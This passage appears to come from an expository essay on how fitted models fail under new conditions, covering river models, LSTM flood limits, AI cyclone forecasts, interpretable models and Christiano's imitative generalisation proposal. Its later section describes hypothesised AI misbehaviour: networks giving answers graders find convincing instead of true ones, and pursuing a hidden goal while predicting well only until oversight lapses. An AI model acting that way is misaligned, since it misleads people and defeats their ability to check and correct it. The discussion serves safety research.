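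Each transferred model was compared with the same model fitted directly to the test period. If the directly fitted model has an error of 10 and the transferred one an error of 12, the transfer has raised the error by 20%. This separates the error added by moving the parameters from faults the model has in any period.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Cost of transfer, similar rainfall | Cost of transfer, fitting period 15% wetter |
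|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 4 | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 7 | 20% | 30% |

Performance fell more when models fitted on wet years were applied to dry years than the reverse. Changes in temperature had no comparable effect on this measure. The models also tended to overestimate total flow after fitting on wetter years and to underestimate it after fitting on drier ones. On average, predicted total flow was off by about 20% when rainfall differed by 10% to 20% between the two periods and potential evaporation (the amount the air could take up if water were plentiful) differed by 1% to 2%.

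In a dry region, a small misjudgment of the water balance can cause errors of this size. At the study's median values of 860 millimetres of rain and 120 of flow, about 740 millimetres of rain do not become flow. Misjudging that amount by 5% changes the predicted flow by 37 millimetres, or 31%. Coron and colleagues suspect that calibration balances the water budget by compensating for errors, for example in the rainfall measurements or in groundwater flow between catchments. That compensation would fail when those errors change.

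A hydrologist could have identified this kind of failure beforehand. *Pathologies of hydrological models used in changing climatic conditions* (Coron, Andréassian and colleagues, 2011) had reviewed the known ways in which fitted parameters transfer badly. Vaze and colleagues had tested four models on 61 catchments in the same part of Australia. They found the results generally acceptable if rainfall was no more than 15% below or 20% above that of the fitting period, a limit that users can check with rainfall measurements before using a model.

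But the limit describes an average river, and individual rivers differed. On the Rose River, the predictions were much the same whichever decade the model was fitted to. On Pranjip Creek, where the climate had varied similarly, the predictions ranged widely, and the models fitted to the wettest decades gave the highest flows. Coron and colleagues tried various ways of relating the size of the failures to properties of the catchments or their climates, but none worked. They did notice that the largest failures occurred where little of the rain becomes flow.

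*Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian and colleagues, 2009) tested GR4J on 600 French catchments, where it did almost as well in the differential split-sample test as in the ordinary one. The median scores were 0.79 and 0.80 respectively, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Australia's climate varies unusually strongly from decade to decade, which may explain much of the contrast with the French results. GR4J's four parameters do not show how large a change in climate the model can tolerate.

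### Whether the equations or the calibration failed

When a model fails the differential test, its equations may be unable to reproduce both wet and dry years with one set of parameters, or a suitable set may exist that the algorithm didn't pick. Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish these causes in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*. They applied five model structures, with 4 to 13 fitted parameters, to 86 catchments in southern and eastern Australia, for a total of 430 combinations. For each catchment, they set aside the seven consecutive years with the least flow. In 48 catchments, those years began between 2000 and 2004, during the Millennium Drought. In the median catchment, flow in those seven years was 55% lower than in the other years.

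They scored the models with a measure that combines the timing, average and variability of the flow, where 1 is again perfect. Every structure had a median score of at least 0.8 on the other years, which it had been fitted to. In the dry years, GR4J and a modified version of it scored below zero in more than a quarter of the catchments, although these two had fitted the other years best. A structure called IHACRES did better in the dry years, with a median of 0.67.

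Fowler and colleagues then used an algorithm to search for the best available trade-offs between scores in dry years and scores in other years. The results for IHACRES on the Rocky River in South Australia were as follows.

| Parameters chosen to fit | Score in other years | Score in dry years |
|---|---|---|
| Other years only | 0.835 | 0.581 |
| Dry years only | 0.621 | 0.833 |
| Both | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |

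The compromise worsens the score by less than 0.04 in the other years and improves it by more than 0.2 in the dry ones. An algorithm given only data from the other years will never select it, because its score there is slightly worse.

The researchers counted a model as successful if it scored at least 0.7 in both periods. Of the 430 combinations, 282 failed after ordinary calibration, but 155 of those (55%) had a set of parameters that would have succeeded. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share was about 35%. The equations were therefore often better than they appeared in the differential test. Much of the problem was equifinality, meaning that parameter sets that would work in a drought scored nearly the same in the fitting years as sets that would not.

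This is of little help to someone planning a reservoir before a drought, because the algorithm used data from the dry years to find the successful parameters. Fowler and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a climate that has not yet occurred. In practice, all 282 models would have given poor predictions. Even parameters that score well in both periods may do so for the wrong reasons. On the Harvey River in Western Australia, one such set produced ten-year average flows with errors that drifted over the decades.

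The study also shows that a modeller can correct a false assumption and see no improvement, because the calibration algorithm then picks the wrong parameters. Hughes and colleagues had identified a process missing from GR4J and modified the model to include it. In their version, the soil can dry out below the level at which it releases water to the river, so a long drought continues to affect the flow after it ends. Fowler and colleagues found numerous cases in which the differential test showed almost no benefit from this change, while the search over trade-offs showed a clear one.

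In 12 of the 86 catchments, none of the five structures reached 0.7 in both periods. These catchments tended to be drier and flatter, with more severe droughts. Faulty data could also explain some of the failures. In a later paper whose title begins with the same words, Fowler, Coxon and colleagues attribute the slow improvement of such models partly to the difficulty of knowing which failures the equations caused.

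### Neural networks and extreme floods

Neural networks often predict river flow more accurately than these models do, but hydrologists worried that the networks would be unreliable for extreme events. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) tested this on rivers in the United States by leaving certain high flows out of the training data. It used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal memory from day to day. On the most extreme events, the LSTM beat one conventional model and did only slightly worse than another, according to the summary in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025).

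Baste and colleagues object that no practitioner would deliberately leave known floods out of the training data. They trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments with the floods included, then ran them on storms heavier than the recorded ones.

An LSTM of this kind has an upper limit that follows from its architecture. Each day it computes a list of numbers, 64 in this case, that always lie between −1 and 1. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. With only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, the formula might be

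flow = 2 + 5h₁ − 3h₂

The predicted flow can never exceed 2 + 5 + 3 = 10, however much rain falls. Baste and colleagues calculated that their trained network had a limit of 73 millimetres a day, expressed as a depth of water over the whole catchment. The training data included a flow of 183 millimetres a day, from a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. The network therefore could not reproduce the worst flood in its own training data, even though, like most LSTMs, it did well by the usual measures.

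To create the artificial storms, the researchers took 201 very wet days in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rain with amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the storms grew heavier, the network predicted that a smaller share of the rain would reach the river. Hydrologists would expect the opposite, because soaked ground absorbs little more. A hybrid model, in which a network sets the parameters of conventional equations, did not show this pattern. The experiment can't give the size of the error, because there are no measured flows to compare with the predictions. The researchers also left the temperature and sunshine as recorded, which makes some of the inputs unrealistic.

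Anyone with the weights could have computed the limit of 73 millimetres before a flood. It implies that no catchment will discharge more than 73 millimetres in a day, which is easy to check against the record and plainly false. The falling share of runoff was harder to predict. In the one-day storms, the network's gates, which control how much new information enters its memory, kept out information about the extreme rain. Hydrologists already knew that an LSTM's memory can saturate, with values so close to their limits that further rain hardly changes them, but in these storms the memory was not fully saturated. Using a larger network or adding 531 American catchments to the training data helped but did not reliably solve the problem.

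### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and forecasts further ahead by taking its own predictions as input. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

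Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a third version, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong cyclones, to test whether the amount of data mattered. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

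The first and third versions forecast these cyclones fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The second version, which had no strong cyclones in its training data, produced forecasts that barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in that data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. It scored about as well as the other versions on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strong ones.

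Training on strong cyclones from other oceans made a large difference. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic, and tested each on the ocean it had missed. Both forecast that every test cyclone would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, the version without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on everything. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs indirectly reveal the location. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same idea for the 2024 rain in Dubai, which was unprecedented there.

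Training on storms outside the tropics did not help, although many of them had pressures below 988 hPa. These storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere instead of from warm, moist air, and low pressure is a much less consistent sign of high winds in them. Before the experiment, someone could have stated the assumption that future cyclones will resemble past ones, but the experiment was needed to show that they had to be alike in how they work, and that neither location nor pressure alone was decisive.

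One reason to trust a forecast at strengths nobody has recorded is that it follows the equations of physics. In a cyclone, the wind away from the surface approximately balances the pressure difference and the forces from rotation. This balance holds at every distance from the centre in ERA5's cyclones, but it did not hold within about 200 kilometres of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts. The version trained on the full dataset departed from the balance about as badly and still forecast the strong cyclones, so Sun and colleagues doubt that imposing the balance would be enough. They expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty, but tested only FourCastNet.

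Tests on real cyclones give neither AI nor physics-based models a clear lead. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, which runs many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. For about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that they could score, the AI model FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the ensemble did. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate range, while the ensemble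 stayed within 10% on average.

A forecaster could have predicted this weakness from the training data. The developers first trained both models on ERA5, and Dulac and colleagues had shown in 2024 that ERA5 underestimates cyclones' maximum winds. The developers then trained the models further on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, but the forecasts remained too weak.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. The paper reports that the system forecast intensity better than specialised regional models, which use very fine grids, even though its inputs were coarser than those of global models. A fine grid is therefore not essential for forecasting intensity, and the weak winds in earlier AI models' forecasts were probably due more to their training data.

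### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, an older example from public health, estimated flu cases in the United States from the volume of certain Google searches. An algorithm had selected these searches because their volume rose and fell with official flu figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) describes how the system missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and later overestimated flu for long periods.

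The developers had seen a sign of the first problem when they removed searches about high-school basketball, which followed the flu figures only because both peak in winter. They could therefore have asked whether the remaining searches would track an outbreak in spring. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine, such as suggesting related searches, contributed to the later errors. An outsider could hardly have checked whether such changes were affecting the estimates, but Google was better placed to check because it was making the changes.

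### Foreseeing a failure and explaining it afterwards

Readable equations did not make these models consistently more accurate under new conditions, and they helped less than one might expect in predicting when the models would fail. Hydrologists could say beforehand that a model fitted on wet years would probably overestimate the flow in dry ones, but they knew this mainly from earlier tests on other rivers. Similar tests also produced the limit of 15% less rainfall. Hydrologists could not tell from the equations that predictions would be poor for Pranjip Creek but not for the Rose River. The most exact warning in any of these cases, the limit of 73 millimetres, came from a neural network's weights.

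A water manager can still use a warning that the model may overpredict, for instance by planning for less water than it predicts. But a margin based on the average river would be unnecessary on the Rose River and perhaps too small on Pranjip Creek.

The equations were more useful for explaining a failure after it happened. Fowler and colleagues could check whether any parameters would have worked because they had 13 or fewer to search over, which would be harder with the Swiss LSTM's more than 20,000 weights. Hughes and colleagues could add a particular process to GR4J because its equations refer to soil and stored water. But where no suitable parameters existed, nobody could say for certain whether the equations or the data were at fault.

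Hindsight makes all of these judgements uncertain. Sun and colleagues considered it plausible that a network trained without strong cyclones would learn the physics from weaker storms, although it seems obvious now that it would forecast weak ones. None of these studies had experts write down, before a model was run, which rivers or cyclones it would get wrong. A fairer comparison would collect such predictions for a readable model and a neural network on the same rivers, and score the experts as well as the models.

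## Models built so that their assumptions can be read

Hydrologists wrote the equations of the river models, and calibration only set their parameters. A modeller can also let an algorithm find the form of a relation, as a neural network does, but limit it to forms that a person can read. The main designs of this kind are generalized additive models, symbolic regression, hybrid models and programs written by a language model.

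### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model adds up one curve for each variable:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The algorithm can give each curve almost any shape, but each curve depends on only one variable, so a single graph shows everything the model does with a patient's age, for example. If the model predicts a probability p, the score is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

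To decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. The model has a curve for each of 46 variables and a heat map for each of ten pairs of variables that act together. For an otherwise average patient, being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the score, which raises the predicted risk of death from 10.9% to 14.7%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 and raises the risk to about 25%.

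In the graph for asthma, a history of the disease lowers the risk. The pattern is real, but it comes from treatment. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. These invented numbers show how such care can reverse the apparent effect of a disease:

| Care | Deaths among patients with asthma | Deaths among patients without asthma |
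|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Ordinary | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) |
| All patients | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 1,120 of 10,000 (11.2%) |

Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care, but a model that doesn't know about the care sees only the bottom row.

The model therefore assumes that future patients with asthma will get the same care as those in the records. A hospital would break that assumption by using the model to send low-risk patients home, much like the government that acts on a fitted inflation equation. An insurer that only estimates costs would not change patients' care, so Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

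Researchers on a project in the 1990s had already decided against using a neural network because of the asthma pattern. A separate system that learned readable rules from one of the project's data sets found the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers inferred that their more accurate network had learned it too. They could have corrected that error, but they didn't know what else the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. Twenty years later, the curves showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern, though it didn't appear in the rules. A readable model may therefore miss some of what an unreadable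 model has learned from the same data.

Readers need outside knowledge to interpret the curves. Only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could recognise the assumption behind that graph. In the heart-rate data, 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero, meaning that staff didn't measure it or considered it normal. Nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve isn't based on any data in that range.

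A model can also have too many terms for anyone to check them all. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. They fitted this model to records from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on records from 2013, which is a mild test of new conditions. It did as well as the best unreadable method. In the pneumonia study, the test patients came from the same set of records as the training patients, so the results can't show how badly the model would do for asthma patients who got no special care. Researchers would have to withhold that care from patients to collect the evidence.

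### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula. The user supplies the inputs and some operations, such as addition, division and powers. In the common genetic version, the program generates random formulas, keeps the best, and then alters and recombines them over many rounds. (Researchers can also apply it to a trained network's predictions instead of the original data.) *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as

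error + λ × complexity

where the complexity might be the number of terms. Without a penalty, longer formulas start to fit the noise, as *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) found. But no value of λ is obviously right, so programs usually return a list with the most accurate formula of each length.

PySR, a widely used program, recommends one formula from the list by calculating how much the logarithm of the error falls for each unit of added complexity. Suppose the best formula of complexity 5 has an error of 100, the best of complexity 7 has 25, and the best of complexity 15 has 20. The step from 5 to 7 scores ln(100/25)/2, or 0.69, and the step from 7 to 15 scores ln(25/20)/8, or 0.03, so PySR would recommend the formula of complexity 7.

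Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, used symbolic regression to estimate how much of a climate model's grid cell is cloudy. Their data came from a much finer simulation, with cells about 2.5 kilometres wide. They chose a formula from roughly 600 candidates. It has 11 fitted parameters and uses humidity, temperature, cloud water, cloud ice and the change of humidity with height. They tested it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, where cloud ice reaches twice the highest value in the simulation.

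Every method did badly on ERA5 without refitting. The networks with few inputs had the smallest errors, typically about 17 percentage points of cloud cover. The researchers then refitted each method to small or large samples of ERA5. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Test | Formula | Network with the same five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, days held out from fitting | 10.2 | about 8 |
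| ERA5, after refitting to one column of air at one time | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| ERA5, after refitting to 100 columns at all times | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The formula did better than the network when a few new observations were available, because its 11 parameters need little data. It had no advantage when there were no new observations, and the network did better when there were many.

The formula's readability also helped Grundner and colleagues find and correct an error. Cloud cover should not fall when humidity rises. By differentiating the formula, they found that it broke this condition in about 1% of cases, and they corrected it with a lower limit on humidity. A network with 24 inputs broke the same condition above 95% humidity, and they thought that network would be difficult to correct in a similar way.

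*Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) describes the behaviour of such formulas outside their data as transparent. A reader can work out that, as temperature rises without limit, this formula predicts complete cloud cover if relative humidity is above 60% and a clear sky if it is below. That is physically unrealistic, so a user knows not to trust the formula in extreme heat. It is harder to tell how well the fitted coefficients will carry over to other data. When the researchers refitted the formula to ERA5, the coefficients of the linear terms stayed stable, but another coefficient shrank by a factor of 2.5.

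A readable formula can also be one of many that fit equally well. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), which concerns collisions of atomic nuclei, researchers ran PySR 25 times. Some of the resulting equations had similar accuracy and length but gave noticeably different surfaces when plotted. The researchers chose among these by picking the equation closest to the output of a neural network, so a model that can't be read helped to determine the result, and a reader can't tell this from the published equation.

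### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the known physical equations and uses a network for the unknown part. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) describes one for rivers:

parameters = network(weather, properties of the catchment)

flow = HBV(parameters, weather)

HBV is a conventional river model. Gradient descent through HBV's equations trains a neural network to supply parameters that produce the right flow. Readers can inspect HBV's equations and the water it calculates in each store, but they cannot see why the network produces particular parameters.

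The network can absorb errors in the equations, as the simple machine shows. Suppose a modeller keeps the false equation y = bx but lets a network choose b for each effort. The network can match the real output exactly by lowering b from 0.65 near zero effort to 0.54 at an effort of 4. The equation still looks like physics, but it no longer rules out any output, because some value of b can produce each one. Calling b the "conversion rate" is also wrong, since the true rate is constant and friction causes the decline. Beyond the data, the predictions depend on how the network extrapolates b. If b continued in a straight line, the model would predict an output of 3.6 at an effort of 20, where the real output is 6.5, and negative output above an effort of 28. The network now does the job of the model discrepancy, but the model states no condition on how friction behaves.

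Hydrologists have begun to look for this. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) propose using entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to diagnose whether a hybrid effectively bypasses its physical constraints. The same group applies the approach to river models in *When physics gets in the way* (2026). Earlier, *To bucket or not to bucket* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) examined hybrids whose parameters change over time, which gives the network more freedom to compensate. It found that these hybrids did not outperform purely data-driven models, and that their remaining advantage was giving access to quantities they were not trained on, such as stored water. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found hybrids about as accurate as LSTMs on extreme events.

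Building a true physical law into a model can make its predictions worse when the data are wrong. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that forcing models to balance the water budget appeared to reduce their overall skill. Rain gauge errors might explain part of this, because they can keep the recorded water from balancing even though the catchment conserves mass. If a gauge catches only 90 of every 100 millimetres that fall, a model that must account for exactly 90 can get the flow right only by getting the evaporation wrong.

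A hybrid can use a readable formula in place of the network. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put their cloud formula into the global atmosphere model ICON. At first the simulated radiation differed significantly from observations. An algorithm then adjusted 24 parameters, some in the formula and others elsewhere in the model's treatment of clouds and convection. In a simulation of 1979 to 1999, the error in cloud cover was 15% lower worldwide than in an automatically tuned version of the original model, and 76% lower over the Southern Ocean. But because the algorithm adjusted the formula and other parts of the model together, the match to observations doesn't test the formula alone.

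To simulate new conditions, the researchers warmed the sea surface by 4 °C. Total cloud cover fell by 1.65% and cloud tops rose, as expected from physical reasoning. There are no observations of such a climate, so the response is plausible but its accuracy is untested.

### Models written by language models

Statisticians often build a model by proposing it, fitting it, checking where it fails, and revising it. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024) automates this cycle by having a language model write each candidate as a probabilistic program, which is code that describes a partly random process that could have produced the data. People can read the program, and a separate algorithm fits its parameters.

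*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system, MDA, that also chooses which experiments to run. It keeps a pool of candidate models, fits each one, and weights it by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. It then runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most. If the best candidate still predicts poorly, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes new candidates.

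In one test, the task was to find the law relating the speed of a simulated chemical reaction to seven quantities, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. Murphy compared MDA with LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with PySR. The table shows three reactions after 15 experiments, with each law's error on new experiments in brackets. Murphy counts an error below 0.05 as a pass.

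| True law | Law found by MDA | Law found by LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| The rate levels off at high concentration | Correct form (0.002) | Correct form (0.011) |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | Correct form with three unnecessary factors (0.033) | A product of powers, including temperature to the power 25.8 (0.750) |
| The rate rises as a power of concentration | The rate levels off (0.115) | A product of powers (0.018) |

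The power of 25.8 is an obvious warning sign, because it means a small change in temperature would have an enormous effect. MDA's law for the third reaction is more misleading, because it looks like a textbook formula. But a chemist can see that it implies a maximum rate and test that with one experiment at high concentration.

Another test used simulated nerve cells, in which channels open and close at random. For one cell, a version of MDA that included this randomness had an error of 0.38 on new electrical stimuli, compared with 7.41 for a version that left it out. A reader can see in the program whether the randomness is included, which would be hard to find in a network.

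MDA also predicted better than the same language model when Murphy gave that model the data and asked it for predictions directly. Writing the assumptions down therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, although MDA had the help of numerical fitting and simulation. The tests also favour MDA in some respects, because the chemical reactions were built to follow short formulas and Murphy supplied nine standard mechanisms at the start. All the new experiments came from the same simulators as the old ones, so they are weak tests of prediction in unfamiliar conditions.

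The pool of programs shows which explanations MDA considered, but not which ones the language model failed to propose, or why. Different hidden mechanisms can predict the same experimental results, so Murphy scores the predictions and doesn't claim to recover the true mechanism.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead of building unreadable models and explaining them afterwards. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors say that this need not sacrifice much accuracy on tabular data (data whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or blood pressure), because most methods are about equally accurate on it.

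They suggest the reason may be what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is underspecification seen as an opportunity. If thousands of models share the best score, some may be simple enough to read, and choosing one of those does not lower the score.

The two hospital studies by Caruana and colleagues support this. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died (or returned to hospital) than to a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

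| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Some readable models are less accurate than neural networks, even on tables. On another pneumonia data set from the 1990s, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the cloud data, which are also a table, with 24 named quantities for each cell, the best network's typical error was 5.5 percentage points, against 10.2 for the formula. Rudin's claim is therefore a good reason to try a readable model first, but it doesn't guarantee that one will match the best network.

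The evidence from rivers and weather is less favourable. According to *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025), conventional river models are still generally less accurate than data-driven ones. In the cyclone forecasts, AI models predicted tracks better overall but often made the winds too weak.

Part of the gap may come from calibration rather than the equations. *Beware of complexity bias* reports that HBV fits the years used for its calibration better than an LSTM predicts new years. The comparison favors HBV, because its parameters were chosen to match those years, but it suggests that the equations could predict new years better if the calibration algorithm found parameters that also work outside the calibration years.

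*Interpretable Machine Learning* extends the claim to images, stating that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer-vision benchmarks. But "interpretable" means less for images than for tables. Rudin's group has built classifiers that match parts of a new picture to parts of training pictures. A user can see the matches, but an ordinary network still determines which parts count as similar, and its assumptions remain hidden. For language, nobody has built a readable model that can write or answer questions nearly as well as a large network.

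### Misreading a readable model

When variables are correlated, a reader can understand every term in a model and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the example with two identical rain gauges, one model that fit perfectly gave them weights of 1.2 and −0.2. Someone who read only the second weight would conclude that rain lowers the river. In the cloud study, the coefficient for the change of humidity with height was positive in some models and negative in others.

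Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves would change if they added or removed correlated variables and refitted the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives asthma as an example. If the records had included the treatment each patient received, asthma would probably have raised the predicted risk instead of lowering it. The original graph correctly shows what the model computes, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about asthma.

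Correlation between variables also makes repairs uncertain. An analyst could delete the asthma column and refit the model, but the records also list wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the curves for those variables could absorb part of asthma's effect. Editing the finished graph avoids this. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes a tool for such edits and uses the same pneumonia data, where predicted risk falls after age 100. One edit added only two false alarms. Two unreadable tree-based models had learned the same pattern, but it was harder to detect in them.

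The small loss of accuracy doesn't show that an edit is right, because the test patients received the same care as the rest. Setting the asthma term to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference to an untreated patient, which is probably false. To raise the term instead, a doctor would have to estimate its value, because it can't be determined from these records.

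## Having people judge the assumptions before the model predicts

A doctor who corrects the asthma curve brings in outside knowledge after an algorithm has fitted the model. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed asking for people's judgement earlier, while the algorithm is still choosing among assumptions. His proposal was meant for large neural networks, which have no curves for a doctor to correct.

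### Why Christiano thinks networks use the wrong prior

A network's inductive bias acts as its prior, and Christiano points out that this prior is odd. Depending on the training procedure, it may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that performs best when random parts of it are switched off during training. None of these is close to what a sensible person would believe after studying the same data. As a result, networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways that people would not endorse.

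Christiano's essay *Better priors as a safety problem* argues that this endangers people as well as wasting data. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a commentary written for an AI safety training programme, describes two dangers. The first concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to give either true answers or the answers its graders would find most convincing. Both approaches score the same on questions the graders can check, but giving convincing answers may be simpler to learn because it involves only information that people can verify. The second danger is that a network develops an unrelated goal and predicts well only as a means to it. It might then stop predicting well once nobody can check or correct it.

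To explain how a goal could arise from a bad prior, Christiano imagines a clumsy programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times. A 1,000-character program then takes 10,000 characters. The programmer could instead write a 200-character translator for an ordinary language, which takes 2,000 characters, and add the original 1,000, for a total of 3,000. (The lengths are invented.) A search for the shortest program would therefore find one that contains a better language. Christiano argues that a search with a poor prior may similarly find a program that contains a reasoner with a better prior, and that this reasoner may have its own aims.

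Christiano thinks it is unclear how serious these problems are in practice, and the argument about hidden reasoners rests on thought experiments. There is much better evidence that training often produces models that follow rules a person would reject, such as the ink detector and the copies of BERT that matched words.

### How imitative generalisation works

Christiano builds up his proposal from an easy case. Suppose a person has a set of past questions with known answers and wants to answer a set of new ones. If both sets are small, the person can study the past questions and then answer the new ones. If there are too many new questions, the person can answer a random sample, and a network trained on those answers can answer the rest. If there is also too much past data for anyone to study, the person needs a summary. Christiano calls this summary z, a text of background claims that the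 person takes as given. It might contain rules for extrapolating trends, general assumptions and estimates of important quantities.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gives a simplified version, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. An algorithm searches for the z that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the text before they see the data. The second term adds up, over each past case x, the probability that a person who accepts z would assign to the recorded answer y. A text scores well if people find it believable and can use it to get the past cases right.

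People could not judge millions of texts and cases, so networks learn to imitate their judgements:

1. People compare pairs of candidate texts and choose the more plausible one. A network learns to predict these choices.
2. People look at individual past cases and judge how likely each answer would be if z were true. A second network learns to predict those judgements.
3. The algorithm searches for the best text with the help of both networks. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of these too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
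4. People receive the winning text and use it to answer a random sample of the new questions.
5. A final network learns to imitate these answers and then answers the remaining new questions.

Generalisation happens in the fourth step, where people decide what the text implies for new questions that may differ greatly from the old ones. In ordinary training, the network's inductive bias would determine how it generalises to these questions. Here the final network only has to predict in-distribution, filling in answers between examples from the same set of new questions.

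The sample has to come from the new questions, because a held-out score on old ones could miss failures on the new ones. Developers can set aside some of the people's answers and measure how often the network reproduces them. They still can't detect a false claim in z this way, because people who relied on the claim would make the same mistake as the network. Developers also need the new questions before the network answers them, and people have to answer a fresh sample if conditions change again.

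Even a good result on the sample only limits the average error. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that very rarely gives a catastrophic answer. Suppose it learns from 1,000 answers, then gives 10,000 more, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers on the first 1,000 questions, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one on the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that this problem needs a separate solution. His aim was to make the network's typical answer right, which ordinary training does not ensure under new conditions.

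### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what a dog breed is but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. Barnes supposes that two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, but in the invented numbers below, for 100 labelled photographs, the wrong rule fits better. The fourth column gives the probability that a person using the text would assign to each photograph's correct label. Logarithms are natural.

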